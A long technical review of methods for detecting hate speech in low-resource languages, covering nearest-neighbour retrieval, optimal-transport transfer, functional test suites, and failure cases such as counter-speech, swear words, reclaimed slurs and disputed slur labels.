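In *Transferring Knowledge via Neighborhood-Aware Optimal Transport for Low-Resource Hate Speech Detection*, Bose, Illina and Fohr (2022) tested how kNN+ handles a change of dataset. They used code from Sarwar and colleagues to run the cross-encoder on three English hate-speech datasets collected in different ways. The cross-encoder started from the same ordinary BERT model as the baselines, so it had no advantage from paraphrase training. With 400 labelled training posts from the target dataset, it did worse than sequential fine-tuning in five of six dataset pairings. Raising the number of neighbours from 10 to as many as 50 made little difference.

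### How many of the languages are low-resource

The kNN+ experiments cover eight languages: Albanian, Croatian, English, German, Italian, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. The paper mislabels Croatian as Hungarian, and so counts six language families instead of five. Glavaš and colleagues, who commissioned the translations, confirm that the language is Croatian.

Sarwar and colleagues use "low-resource" to describe the size of a dataset. They call the translated set low-resource because it has 600 comments per language, so German counts as low-resource in their experiment. If the term applies to the language itself, Albanian is the clearest case. Glavaš and colleagues chose it as an example of a language with few resources. They later describe Turkish in similar terms, but the kNN+ experiments alone had 3,000 labelled Turkish comments.

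The case for kNN+ in a clearly low-resource language therefore rests on 100 translated Albanian comments. The experiments include no African, South Asian or Indigenous American languages, and results from these eight may not carry over well to them. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) compared transfer of hate-speech training data across 14 languages. Of the factors it measured, similarity between the languages best predicted which pairs worked. Six of the eight kNN+ languages besides English are related to it. Tamil and Quechua are unrelated to English, as is Turkish, so the gain in Turkish is the most encouraging result for such languages.

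### Matching posts by optimal transport

Bose and colleagues used kNN+ as a baseline for their own method. They objected that kNN+ trains on whether labels agree but makes no direct use of how close each neighbour is. They also wanted to use more neighbours than kNN+ can fit into memory during training.

Their method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Here the places are posts, and γᵢⱼ is the amount moved from source post i to target post j. The larger it is, the more the source post influences what the model learns about the target post. The plan minimises:

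Σ γᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ + Λ

The cost cᵢⱼ depends on the distance d between the embeddings of the two posts and on a penalty ℓ when their labels differ:

cᵢⱼ = α × d(i, j) + β × ℓ(yᵢ, yⱼ)

The term Λ spreads the transfers out and relaxes the rule that every post must send or receive its full share. Without that relaxation, a source post with no good match would still have to send its full share to target posts. The method uses neighbours only to adjust the costs. If source post i is not among the k nearest neighbours of target post j, the method replaces their cost with the highest cost in the batch, so the plan mostly avoids that pair.

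Training alternates between two steps. The system first fixes the classifier and finds the optimal plan, using embeddings from Sentence-BERT, an English encoder. It then fixes the plan and trains BERT to place strongly linked posts closer together and give them the same label, while also training it on the labelled target posts as usual. After training, only the fine-tuned BERT classifier is kept. It classifies posts without an index or a search, so it is as fast as any fine-tuned model, but a reviewer has no retrieved neighbours to inspect.

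With the settings Bose and colleagues used (α = 0.05 and β = 10), labels matter much more than distance. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine similarity. The distance term is therefore 0.02 for a neighbour with a similarity of 0.8 and 0.05 for one with a similarity of 0.5, both far smaller than the penalty for different labels. In one version of the method, removing the label term lowered the average F1 over the six pairings from 70.7 to 68.6, and removing the distance term lowered it to 69.3.

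The main results are averages over five training runs. The datasets are Waseem (tweets, mostly about sexism), Vidgen (posts written to fool classifiers) and Ethos (comments from YouTube and Reddit). "Transport" leaves out the neighbour rule, and the last column shows the basic version with that rule.

| Source → target | Target only | Sequential fine-tuning | kNN+ cross-encoder | Transport | Transport with neighbours |
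|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen → Waseem | 64.0 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 65.4 | 65.6 |
| Ethos → Waseem | 64.0 | 65.0 | 68.4 | 66.6 | 67.4 |
| Waseem → Vidgen | 68.8 | 67.0 | 65.6 | 70.0 | 71.6 |
| Ethos → Vidgen | 68.8 | 70.8 | 68.8 | 71.4 | 73.2 |
| Vidgen → Ethos | 69.6 | 79.8 | 76.8 | 73.6 | 73.8 |
| Waseem → Ethos | 69.6 | 70.2 | 67.6 | 74.6 | 72.6 |
| Average | 67.5 | 69.3 | 67.8 | 70.3 | 70.7 |

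Transport with neighbours has the best average, and it beats sequential fine-tuning in five of the six pairings. But it scores only 0.4 points higher on average than transport without neighbours, which is less than the usual variation between training runs. Bose and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion because they compare plain transport with the best of four neighbour versions in each pairing, which gives the neighbour versions more chances to score higher.

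Random batching may partly explain why the effect is small. Each batch has 32 source posts and 32 target posts, or 1,024 pairs. With about 33,000 Vidgen posts as the source and k = 10, fewer than one batch in three would contain a true neighbour pair. In the others, every pair would have the same cost, so the plan could not favour any source post over another. Bose and colleagues tried k up to 500, which would give about 16 neighbour pairs per batch. They also tried training only on source posts that are neighbours of some target post, which made training faster but did not consistently improve accuracy.

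The exception in the table is transfer from Vidgen to Ethos, where sequential fine-tuning scores six points higher. Vidgen is large and, like Ethos, covers hate against many groups, so Bose and colleagues think learning from all of it worked better than concentrating on neighbours. The same might be true for a platform with a broad English collection and a few hundred labelled local examples.

All three datasets are in English. Bose and colleagues propose using LaBSE to find neighbours in other languages, but leave that to future work. They also expect the method to help less when even the nearest source posts are far from the target posts, which could well happen with Tamil insults that have no English counterpart.

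## Using neighbours to select training data

Bose and colleagues used neighbours only during training, and only in English. In *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval*, Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) use a simpler method across languages. They take a few labelled posts in the target language, retrieve similar labelled posts from a multilingual pool, and fine-tune a classifier on both.

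The retrieved posts serve as training examples and don't vote on new posts. As in Bose's method, the trained classifier needs no index, but reviewers have no neighbours to inspect. A newly labelled post has no effect until the team retrains the classifier.

### From 20 posts to a training set

Suppose a team has 20 labelled Tamil posts and wants 2,000 more training examples.

1. Compute the embedding of every labelled post in the pool with BGE-M3, which produces 1,024 numbers per post.
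2. Compute the embeddings of the 20 Tamil posts in the same way.
3. For each Tamil post, find the k closest posts in the pool.
4. Combine the 20 lists, remove exact duplicates, and keep searching until there are 2,000 different posts.
5. Add the 20 Tamil posts and fine-tune the classifier on all 2,020.

The measure of closeness is Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between a target post t and a pool post s:

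d(t, s) = √( Σ (tᵢ − sᵢ)² )

If all embeddings have the same length, this ranks posts in the same order as cosine similarity. The retrieved set R is the union of the lists for the m target posts:

R = TopK(t₁, k) ∪ TopK(t₂, k) ∪ … ∪ TopK(tₘ, k)

With 20 Tamil posts and k = 100, R has at most 2,000 posts, and fewer if the lists overlap. In *Data-Efficient Finetuning Using Cross-Task Nearest Neighbors*, Ivison, Smith and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of union for other language tasks, and overlap made it 5 to 50 times smaller than m × k. A hub does less damage here than in plain kNN because it enters the training set once instead of voting on hundreds of queries.

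The search doesn't use labels, and each retrieved post keeps the label it had in its original dataset. Every example has the same weight in training, and the 20 Tamil posts make up only 1% of the training set. The classifier is XLM-T, a version of XLM-R further pretrained on 198 million tweets. It is small enough to train on old gaming graphics cards.

### Results in eight languages

The pool contains 265,671 posts from 14 datasets. About 67% are in English and 17% in Turkish, and 37% are labelled "hate". The target languages are Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. For each one, Ghorbanpour and colleagues removed that language's posts from the pool. They also left out an English dataset that was partly translated to make the German one, and another that shares a source with the Turkish one.

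The experiments covered 12 amounts of target-language data, from 10 to 2,000 labelled examples, with five random seeds for each. The table shows macro F1 out of 100.

| Test language | 20 labels | 20 labels + 2,000 retrieved | 2,000 labels | 2,000 labels + 2,000 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 48.1 | 68.6 | 72.7 | 71.7 |
| Turkish | 55.4 | 70.1 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| German | 45.0 | 59.1 | 73.8 | 77.8 |
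| Italian | 54.3 | 67.1 | 76.4 | 77.6 |
| Spanish | 49.9 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 80.7 |
| Arabic | 51.7 | 61.7 | 66.9 | 70.2 |
| Hindi | 46.9 | 53.7 | 57.1 | 60.5 |
| French | 47.3 | 53.9 | 51.8 | 53.3 |

Retrieving 2,000 posts raises the score by an average of about 12 points with 20 labels, 6 with 50 labels and 1 with 2,000 labels. At 2,000 labels, retrieval slightly lowers the score in Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish.

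Scores for Hindi and French stay low in every setting, with French never above 57 and Hindi never much above 61. Without retrieval, the Hindi classifier scores 46.87 at every size from 10 to 50 labels, which is what a classifier that never flags anything would score. Retrieval raises this to 53.7, so the classifier detects some hate, but still poorly. Only about 12% of the Hindi posts are hateful, so a random sample of ten has no hateful post about 27% of the time. Roughly 40% of the retrieved posts are hateful, so they supply most of the examples of hate.

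The more demanding baseline, from Röttger and colleagues, fine-tunes first on English and then on the target language. Ghorbanpour and colleagues ran it with 20,000 posts from each of three English datasets and reported the best of the three. The results are averages over all 12 label sizes.

| Test language | Labels only | + 20 | + 200 | + 2,000 | + 20,000 | English first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
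| Turkish | 73.6 | 76.8 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 77.6 | 80.3 |
| Italian | 66.5 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 71.1 | 68.6 | 70.5 |
| Spanish | 65.5 | 67.3 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 68.7 | 73.0 |
| Portuguese | 61.7 | 62.9 | 68.2 | 69.6 | 69.7 | 68.4 |
| Arabic | 59.8 | 63.9 | 66.8 | 66.4 | 65.2 | 65.4 |
| German | 60.1 | 63.0 | 64.8 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| Hindi | 51.0 | 52.4 | 55.1 | 56.3 | 57.1 | 56.7 |
| French | 49.7 | 50.6 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 54.8 | 53.9 |
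| Average | 61.0 | 63.1 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 65.7 | 66.5 |

Retrieving 2,000 posts performs about as well as training on English first. Retrieval uses a tenth as many extra posts and doesn't require choosing the right English dataset. But for Spanish, training on English first does better at 11 of the 12 label sizes, often by four points or more.

### Why more posts stop helping

The average score peaks at 2,000 retrieved posts in four languages, at 200 in Arabic, and at 20,000 in the other three. Ghorbanpour and colleagues also tested 21 amounts between 10 and 100,000 posts in Italian, Arabic, Spanish and German. The average score rose until about 2,000 and then gradually fell, most noticeably when there were few local labels. Ivison and colleagues saw scores rise similarly and then level off or fall, which they attribute to interference from less relevant examples.

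That explanation is plausible, but the decline has other possible causes. With 20,000 retrieved posts, 20 local ones are 0.1% of the training set. The researchers also cut the passes through the data from ten to five once a training set reached about 10,000 posts.

Some of the decline at 20,000 probably comes from training runs that failed outright. The scores contain sudden drops that neither similarity nor dilution can explain. In Turkish with 2,000 retrieved posts, the score is 78.4 with 30 labels, 61.7 with 40 and 78.9 with 50. A Turkish classifier that never flags anything would score about 36.4. If three of the five runs with 40 labels scored 78.6 and the other two never flagged, the average would be:

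(3 × 78.6 + 2 × 36.4) / 5 = 61.7

This is only an inference, because the paper doesn't give scores for individual runs. But similar drops are common in the 20,000 column. In Italian, retrieving 20,000 posts gives a higher score than retrieving 2,000 when there are 10, 30, 40 or 200 labels, and much of its average deficit comes from label counts where the score drops suddenly. A team that repeats the experiment should check each run separately and discard any model that flags nothing on its development posts. Retrieving around 2,000 posts is a sensible starting point, but the evidence for a peak there is weaker than it looks from the averages.

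### Removing near-copies

Removing exact duplicates still leaves posts that differ by a word, or that say the same thing in two languages. Maximum marginal relevance (MMR), an older method from document search, favours posts that are close to the query but unlike those already selected. The system first retrieves at least twice as many candidates as it needs. It then repeatedly picks the candidate v with the highest score:

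MMR(v) = λ × cos(v, q) − (1 − λ) × max cos(v, s)

Here q is the query, the maximum is over the posts s already selected, and λ sets the balance between relevance and variety. Ghorbanpour and colleagues set λ to 0.5. Suppose a Tamil post calls for driving out some families, and there are three English candidates.

| Candidate | Similarity to the query | Similarity to the first pick | MMR score for second pick |
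|---|---|---|---|
| "Throw them out of the neighbourhood" | 0.80 | – | picked first |
| "Throw them all out of the neighbourhood" | 0.79 | 0.98 | −0.095 |
| "Their kind should not live here" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Ordinary retrieval would take the near-copy second. MMR takes the third candidate, which gives the classifier another way of expressing the same hostility.

MMR made almost no difference in the experiments. With 2,000 retrieved posts, it raised the average over the eight languages by less than 0.1 points. The paper highlights Turkish, where MMR added 1.1 points and lifted the method above English-first training. But the suspicious Turkish score of 61.7 lowers the average without MMR by about 1.4 points, so the benefit may come entirely from failed runs.

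### What the search retrieved

Ghorbanpour and colleagues printed ten Spanish or Italian posts, each with its retrieved neighbour and a verdict on the pair. These four pairs show the range.

| Target post | Retrieved post | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Italian call for atheists, gay people and disobedient women to die (hate) | English call for the death penalty for gay people (hate) | Strong match |
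| Spanish "shut up" with an insult (hate) | English "shut up" with an insult (not hate) | Good match |
| Spanish mention of a front page and Arab sheikhs (not hate) | French insult against Arabs (hate) | Keyword match |
| Spanish remark about a man happy in his country (not hate) | English complaint about a girlfriend (hate) | Noise |

The second pair is a problem because its texts are similar but have opposite labels. Training on it teaches the classifier that nearly the same words are hate in Spanish and not hate in English. The labels are opposite in all five Spanish pairs but match in four of the five Italian pairs. The paper argues that the embeddings group posts by their stance towards a target, and the Italian examples fit that claim better than the Spanish ones.

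Ten hand-picked pairs can't establish how often labels conflict, or whether conflicts explain the weak Spanish results. But the datasets in the pool use different definitions, which could produce many conflicts. The Italian dataset counts only hate against immigrants, Muslims and Roma, while one English dataset's definition covers insults towards any target. A team could measure the conflict without new labels by counting how often a local post's label differs from those of its retrieved neighbours.

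Most retrieved posts were English, as expected from the balance of the pool. Some came from other languages, such as Portuguese posts retrieved for French and Turkish posts retrieved for Arabic. Restricting the search to English made little difference. With 2,000 retrieved posts, the multilingual pool averaged 66.6 and the English-only pool 66.1. Nearly all of that gap comes from Italian, where several English-only scores drop suddenly. Without Italian, the gap is 0.1 points. With 200 retrieved posts, the English-only search scored very slightly higher.

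### No comparison with random posts

Ghorbanpour and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to add the same number of random posts from the pool. In their appendix, they vary the encoder, the distance measure, the balance of labels and the weight of the local posts, but they always use retrieved neighbours. The results therefore show that extra hate-speech data helps when local labels are scarce, but not that similar posts help more than random ones.

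Some of the gain may come from longer training. The classifier processes 16 posts at a time and makes ten passes through the data, so it gets 20 updates with 20 posts and 1,270 with 2,020. In a preliminary experiment with 20 retrieved posts, repeating the local posts three times raised the Spanish average from 61.0 to 67.1, although it added no new information. With 2,000 retrieved posts, the repetition added only 0.3 points.

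Two earlier papers compared retrieved neighbours with random examples, on tasks such as answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Ivison and colleagues' model scored 51.3 on average when trained on neighbours and 45.9 when trained on random examples. But it scored 50.4 when the random examples were spread evenly over the source tasks, so most of the gain did not require a similarity search. In *Unsupervised Cross-Task Generalization via Retrieval Augmentation*, by Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), the model scored 40.2 with neighbours from an ordinary sentence encoder and 39.1 with random examples, a difference smaller than the variation between repetitions. Using embeddings from the model being trained raised the score to 43.6, so similarity of meaning may be the wrong guide to which examples are useful.

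Random posts should be an even stronger baseline in a hate-speech pool, because every post there already belongs to the right task. Two results also suggest that choosing posts by similarity may add little over random selection. Retrieval nearly tied with English-first training, and replacing BGE-M3 with LaBSE changed the Spanish and Arabic averages by less than half a point at 2,000 retrieved posts. Similarity could still help, since two encoders might find equally useful posts.

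A team working on Tamil can test on its own data whether the neighbour search helps, by comparing the retrieved posts with random posts that have the same mix of datasets and labels. It would train one classifier with each set, for the same number of updates and with at least five seeds. If the two classifiers score the same, the team can skip the search.

### Tigrinya and Quechua

All eight test languages have plenty of digital text, and the experiments simulate a shortage of labelled data by withholding labels. XLM-R's pretraining data includes all eight languages but not Tigrinya, a Semitic language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, or Quechua. A classifier for Tigrinya or Quechua would have to learn much of the language from the same few labelled posts it uses to learn to detect hate speech.

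Differences in spelling also make retrieval harder. *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (Gaim, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 64% of Tigrinya social media content is in Latin letters instead of the native Ge'ez script. The benchmark's 13,717 labelled YouTube comments include both scripts, so they would be a good test of retrieval.

The labels may not transfer either. Most hateful Tigrinya tweets in AfriHate attack people over politics. None of the 14 definitions in the pool mentions politics, though a few are broad enough to cover it. An English post attacking a party's supporters may well be labelled "not hate", and retrieving it would teach the classifier not to flag similar Tigrinya posts. The level of agreement needed to label a post "hate" also differs. According to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), when four annotators split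 evenly on a Tigrinya tweet, AfriHate's rule favours "hate".

The pool contains no language related to Quechua. The method also requires some labelled posts in the target language, which Ghorbanpour and colleagues acknowledge some communities may not have.

Bokaei and colleagues (2026) cite the retrieval method but don't run it. They tested which languages to combine by fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B, a language model from Meta, on each of 14 languages separately, on all of them together, and on groups that had transferred well to one another.

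| Test language | Own language only | All 14, full data | All 14, equal amounts | Selected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |

Pooling all the languages helped Spanish but badly hurt the four Asian languages. The equal mixture used nearly all of the 2,060 Persian training posts, so missing data can't explain Persian's 13-point drop. The other languages' posts are the likelier cause. The selected groups did better, but Bokaei and colleagues chose them using the same transfer results, which makes the gains look somewhat more certain than they are.

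A team could apply this to retrieval by limiting the pool to languages that transfer well to the target. Amharic is the natural first candidate for Tigrinya because the two languages are related and share a script. AfriHate includes Amharic tweets and uses a definition of hate for them that covers politics. Neither study's data includes a comparable source for Quechua.

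## How neighbours from another language mislead

A better pool contains more suitable posts, but the post closest to the query can still have a label that is wrong for the query. Somebody who condemns a threat repeats most of its words. An Italian who swears at a broken washing machine may use a phrase that, taken literally, insults women. Matching translations more accurately does not remove these errors, because the texts share a subject or vocabulary.

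### Counter-speech that retrieves hate

Counter-speech responds to hate by opposing it, as in the invented Tamil post "He told us to drive those families out. Shame on him." An English index probably contains more threats like the one quoted than posts condemning them, so the post's ten nearest neighbours could all be hateful. A reviewer would find that they share the post's subject but don't condemn anything.

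The usual definition of similarity favours this result. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives a rating scale on which 0 means that two texts have different topics, 0.2 that they share a topic but are not equivalent, and 1 that they are equivalent. The scale has no value for opposites, so two sentences about the colour of a horse that differ only by a "not" count as more similar than two sentences on unrelated subjects.

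In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) measured the effect on English arguments. With each query, they searched for arguments on one side of a named claim. The table shows how often the search returned an argument about the right claim but on the wrong side.

| Search method | Wrong side |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 39.7% |
| The same encoder, plus an off-the-shelf cross-encoder | 38.5% |
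| Fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 2% |
| Fine-tuned encoder, plus the same cross-encoder | 35.3% |

If every claim had equally many arguments for and against, a search that ignored the requested side would score about 50%. The cross-encoder, like the one in kNN+, processes the query and the argument together. Without training on this task, it hardly helped the original encoder and undid most of the gain from fine-tuning.

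Fine-tuning made the encoder more likely to return arguments on the right side of the wrong claim. On one test set, their share rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Sparacino and colleagues reduced this problem in their largest encoder by training on several kinds of wrong answer, including machine-written arguments that kept most of the wording but reversed the position. In a smaller encoder, Instructor-XL, a similar mix of wrong answers pushed the wrong-side rate back up from 17.5% to 31.4%.

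A rule that abstains when the neighbours disagree is little help here. *Counter with Evidence!* (2026), which describes a system for writing replies to hate, measures their agreement with a purity score:

purity = (neighbours with the predicted label) / k

If purity is low, the system considers the two most likely labels instead of one. The Turkish comment has a purity of 0.6, but the Tamil condemnation, with ten hateful neighbours, has a purity of 1. Purity can't reveal an error when all the neighbours have the same wrong label, so a team also needs test sentences with known correct labels.

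### Functional tests

A functional test is a set of short sentences that all do the same thing, such as threaten a group or deny hating it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) provides such tests for Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Native-speaking experts adapted English cases or wrote new ones, mostly as templates with a slot for the name of a group. The tests in each language cover seven groups chosen for that language. Lower-caste people, for example, appear only in the Hindi tests.

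The tests contrast hateful sentences with harmless ones that look like them. One German test uses a swear word to curse a religious group, and its counterpart uses the same word to praise a sexual experience. The two results have to be read together, because a classifier that gets 85% of the threats and 10% of the condemnations right can get at most 10% of threat-and-condemnation pairs right.

Röttger's team fine-tuned XLM-T on hate-speech tweets in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, then tested it on all ten languages. The table shows the percentage of cases it got right in five of them, of which only Italian and Portuguese were training languages.

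| Test | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters | Polish | Italian | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | 85 | 84 | 76 | 89 | 90 |
| Hate that uses a slur | 77 | 64 | 51 | 52 | 77 |
| Harmless swearing | 61 | 57 | 92 | 79 | 79 |
| Positive statements about a group | 48 | 40 | 74 | 81 | 67 |
| Negated hate ("I don't hate them") | 18 | 10 | 35 | 34 | 19 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 10 | 17 | 61 | 38 | 22 |
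| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 10 | 14 | 45 | 32 | 25 |

In Arabic and Hindi, the classifier flags more than half of the positive statements, so its errors on counter-speech come partly from a tendency to flag any text that names a group. But it also flags about three quarters of Portuguese counter-speech, even though it was trained on thousands of Portuguese tweets, so the failure is not mainly one of transfer between languages. The problem was hard to see from ordinary test tweets, on which the classifier's macro F1 was 0.73 in Portuguese and 0.85 in Spanish.

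Newer models have the same weakness. In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) wrote tests for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and ran 12 language models on these and on tests for four languages of Singapore. The models did worst on counter-speech and also struggled with negated hate, but handled threats and slurs well. Their average F1 was lowest in Tagalog, at 67 out of 100, and highest in Vietnamese, at 78. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 83 in Tagalog. Stronger models have come out since, so the order of difficulty is more informative than the scores.

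Sabadin and colleagues also compared their classifiers with the native speakers who had checked the test cases. PolyGuard, a guard model trained in 17 languages, had an AUC of 0.87 in English, 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in romanised Hindi. Individual native speakers scored 0.99, 0.86 and 0.92, so the Arabic and Hindi cases are not inherently unclear. Replacing a small guard model with a larger one from the same family raised the average AUC across nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81, but barely changed it in Arabic and Hindi. The three researchers founded or advise a company that builds moderation software, though they tested none of its products.

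The template sentences in Multilingual HateCheck average 8.5 words and have no surrounding conversation. Many cases come from few templates (only about 20 per language for implicit hate), so thousands of cases provide less independent evidence than the same number of separately written sentences would. Ng and colleagues kept only sentences on which three native speakers all agreed, which makes the answers reliable but removes the contested posts that cause trouble on a platform. They also left deliberate language mixing to future work. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a Hindi suite, added six multilingual tests, and every model tested did very poorly on them.

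### Swear words that insult nobody

Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, showed early on that ordinary swearing can make cross-lingual transfer fail. She fine-tuned mBERT on various combinations of English, Italian and Spanish tweets, treating hate against immigrants and hate against women separately. For hate against immigrants, transfer sometimes worked as well as training in the target language. A model trained on English, for example, scored a macro F1 of 0.63 on Spanish tweets, the same as one trained on Spanish. Transfer worked much less well for hate against women.

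| Training data, hate against women | Italian test | Spanish test |
|---|---|---|
| The test language | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| English | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| The other two languages | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| The other two languages, plus 1% of the local training tweets | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Nozza traced much of the gap to taboo interjections, which are vulgar exclamations of surprise or annoyance. The Italian *porca p\*\*\*\*\*a* joins the word for a pig to an insult for a woman, but people use it much as English speakers use "bloody hell". Of the 294 Italian test tweets with such phrases, the model without Italian training classified 9 correctly and the model trained on Italian classified 291 correctly. Of the 627 Spanish test tweets with a similar word, the model without Spanish training classified 365 correctly and the model trained on Spanish classified 514 correctly.

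A platform using an English index could expect the same confusion, although Nozza did not test nearest neighbours. Her example of a misclassified Italian tweet asks how on earth anyone can break a washing machine. Its neighbours might well be English insults against women, and a reviewer would notice that none of them mentions an appliance. This mismatch makes the error easier to spot than misread counter-speech, if the reviewer knows what the Italian phrase means.

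These phrases appeared in an unusually high share of tweets, 29% in Italian and 78% in Spanish, partly because the datasets' creators had searched for keywords. The phrases would do less damage on a real platform, but labelling a few random local posts would also help less. One per cent of the Italian training data is 25 tweets, and about seven of them would contain such a phrase if the phrases were as common there as in the test set. If a phrase occurred once in a thousand posts, 25 random posts would almost certainly not include it. A team should therefore ask native speakers for common exclamations and label posts that contain them.

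Later tests broadly support the finding. Nozza saw a similar drop with XLM-R, a stronger model. The XLM-T classifier misclassified 43% of harmless swearing in romanised Hindi and 39% in Arabic, but only 8% in Polish, though it wasn't trained on labelled examples from any of the three languages. The problem therefore depends on the language and its swear words, and a lack of labelled data in that language doesn't always cause it.

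In Tagalog, which is closer to the languages at issue, "T\*\*\*\*\*a, ang hirap nun" means roughly "Damn, that was hard," although its first word is a contraction of an insult to somebody's mother. Ng and colleagues give this sentence as an example of hateful profanity aimed at a group, but it names no group. That is probably a slip in the description, and it shows how easily a swear word can determine a label.

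### Groups and coded words missing from the index

A search always returns ten neighbours, even if the index contains nothing about the group under attack. This matters less for explicit threats, which resemble threats against other groups. XLM-T got about 85% of them right in Arabic and Hindi without local labels. Insults that rely on a stereotype or a nickname are harder to flag, because without local knowledge they may look like remarks about work, food or illness.

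Ng and colleagues had experts in each country consult its laws to choose which groups their tests would cover. These include people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam and vulnerable workers in Thailand, groups that an English dataset may barely mention. On machine-written test sentences, models without further training typically had an F1 of 0.70 to 0.78 for hate about religion or ethnicity. For hate about people living with HIV, fine-tuning on general hate-speech data from the region raised F1 from 0.52 to 0.65. None of the training datasets listed HIV as a target, though some had broad categories or no list of targets.

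The name of the group can affect a classifier's output even when the rest of the sentence stays the same. In French, XLM-T had a macro F1 of 0.71 on templates about women and 0.56 on the same templates about gay people. A team can check whether group names have a similar effect on which neighbours are retrieved. For example, it could take an Indonesian template from SEAHateCheck, translated as "We'll keep attacking you [group] until you leave," and insert first a group that is common in the English index, then a local one, counting the flagged neighbours each time. If eight neighbours are flagged for the first group and two for the second, the name is determining the decision.

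Coded words need a different check, since a post may not name the group it targets. For each word, native speakers can write one hostile sentence and one ordinary one, such as *aboki* used as an insult and to mean "friend". If both sentences retrieve the same neighbours, the encoder isn't distinguishing the two meanings. A distance rule would send some of these posts to a person, but only those whose neighbours are far away. A post using a coded word with an innocent everyday meaning may have many close neighbours that are harmless and irrelevant.

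### Reclaimed and quoted words

A group reclaims a slur when its members use it about themselves with pride or affection. Many labelled examples come from searches for slurs, so a post that uses one affectionately is likely to have neighbours that use it to attack people. The reviewer would see the same word in every neighbour, but the speaker and purpose would differ from those of the post.

Sabadin and colleagues found that a small guard model flagged 52% of harmless reclaimed slurs in English. They also describe research in which the accounts of many prominent American drag queens scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because friends in that community trade mock insults. These errors occur even in English, where moderation software works best, so better encoders for other languages won't remove them.

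Little is known about how bad the problem with reclaimed slurs is in other languages. Röttger and colleagues left these slurs out of Multilingual HateCheck because the English cases had no direct equivalents in most of the languages. Ng and colleagues also left them out, saying that the languages they covered had none. But a community may have reclaimed words of its own that don't correspond to the English ones. A team should ask members of the groups concerned for examples before deciding to skip the test.

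Quotation causes similar errors. A news report that quotes a slur, or a victim's complaint that repeats an insult, will retrieve attacks containing the same word. The text often has a clue, such as "he called me", that a trained classifier could learn to use. Reclaimed words may come with no such clue. If a member of a group and a hostile outsider post identical sentences, the two posts have the same embedding and neighbours, so they get the same label. Only information about the author or the conversation can distinguish them.

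In one decision, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered the exceptions to Meta's ban on slurs. The Board had heard that applying these exceptions takes local knowledge that Meta may lack or may not always be able to use. It concluded that Meta must regularly consult targeted minorities in each country to produce good slur lists and guidance for moderators.

### Labels that local speakers reject

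Even a perfect match can have a label that local speakers think is wrong, as happened with one word in Kenya. In February 2025, a Facebook user wrote that remarks by Rigathi Gachagua, a former deputy president, were meant for "tugeges". Citizen Digital's *Meta oversight body considers company's treatment of political expression in Kenya* reports that Meta had classed the word as a slur since January 2024, translating it as an insult to the intelligence of Kikuyu people. Meta's systems removed the comment automatically, and a human reviewer upheld the removal.

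*TLJTs Response to Meta Oversight Board* (2025), a public comment on the case by The Legal Journal on Technology, called that translation an extreme misinterpretation. According to the journal, Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission sees the word more as a political term for blind followers. The Board overturned the removal. Its decision, *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, found that the word should not have qualified as a slur when the user posted it, and that Meta's overbroad response had suppressed political debate.

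The removal was based on a slur list, so it isn't evidence about neighbour search. But an index would repeat the mistake if it contained posts with "tugeges" labelled "hate", and a better encoder would find those posts more reliably. A reviewer who relied on the stored label would miss the error, and human review missed it in this case. Leaving ethnic insults up is also harmful in a country with Kenya's history. The same public comment cites the violence after the 2007 election as a reason to take hate speech there seriously.

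Lists of protected groups can conflict in the same way. Multilingual HateCheck counts age as a protected characteristic, following American, British and European law. The local experts for SEAHateCheck included age for Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam but not for Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines. The label on an English post that insults old people could therefore be right for Thailand but wrong for Malaysia.

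Functional tests won't reveal this fault if their creators discard sentences on which annotators disagree. The team can check for it directly by having Tamil speakers label translations of the 200 indexed posts that Tamil queries retrieve most often, following the platform's rules and without seeing the existing labels. If the majority rejects 30 of the existing labels, the estimated error is 15%, with a margin of about 5 points. The team can then correct those labels, but it should keep the individual votes where the speakers are divided.

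### What is specific to neighbours

Classifiers with no index make most of these errors too. The mBERT model in Nozza's experiments, XLM-T and the guard models all learned from labelled examples but don't retrieve any when they classify a text. Misreading counter-speech, taking swear words literally, mishandling unfamiliar groups and assigning unwelcome labels are problems with cross-lingual transfer, or with hate-speech detection generally, so removing the index would not fix them.

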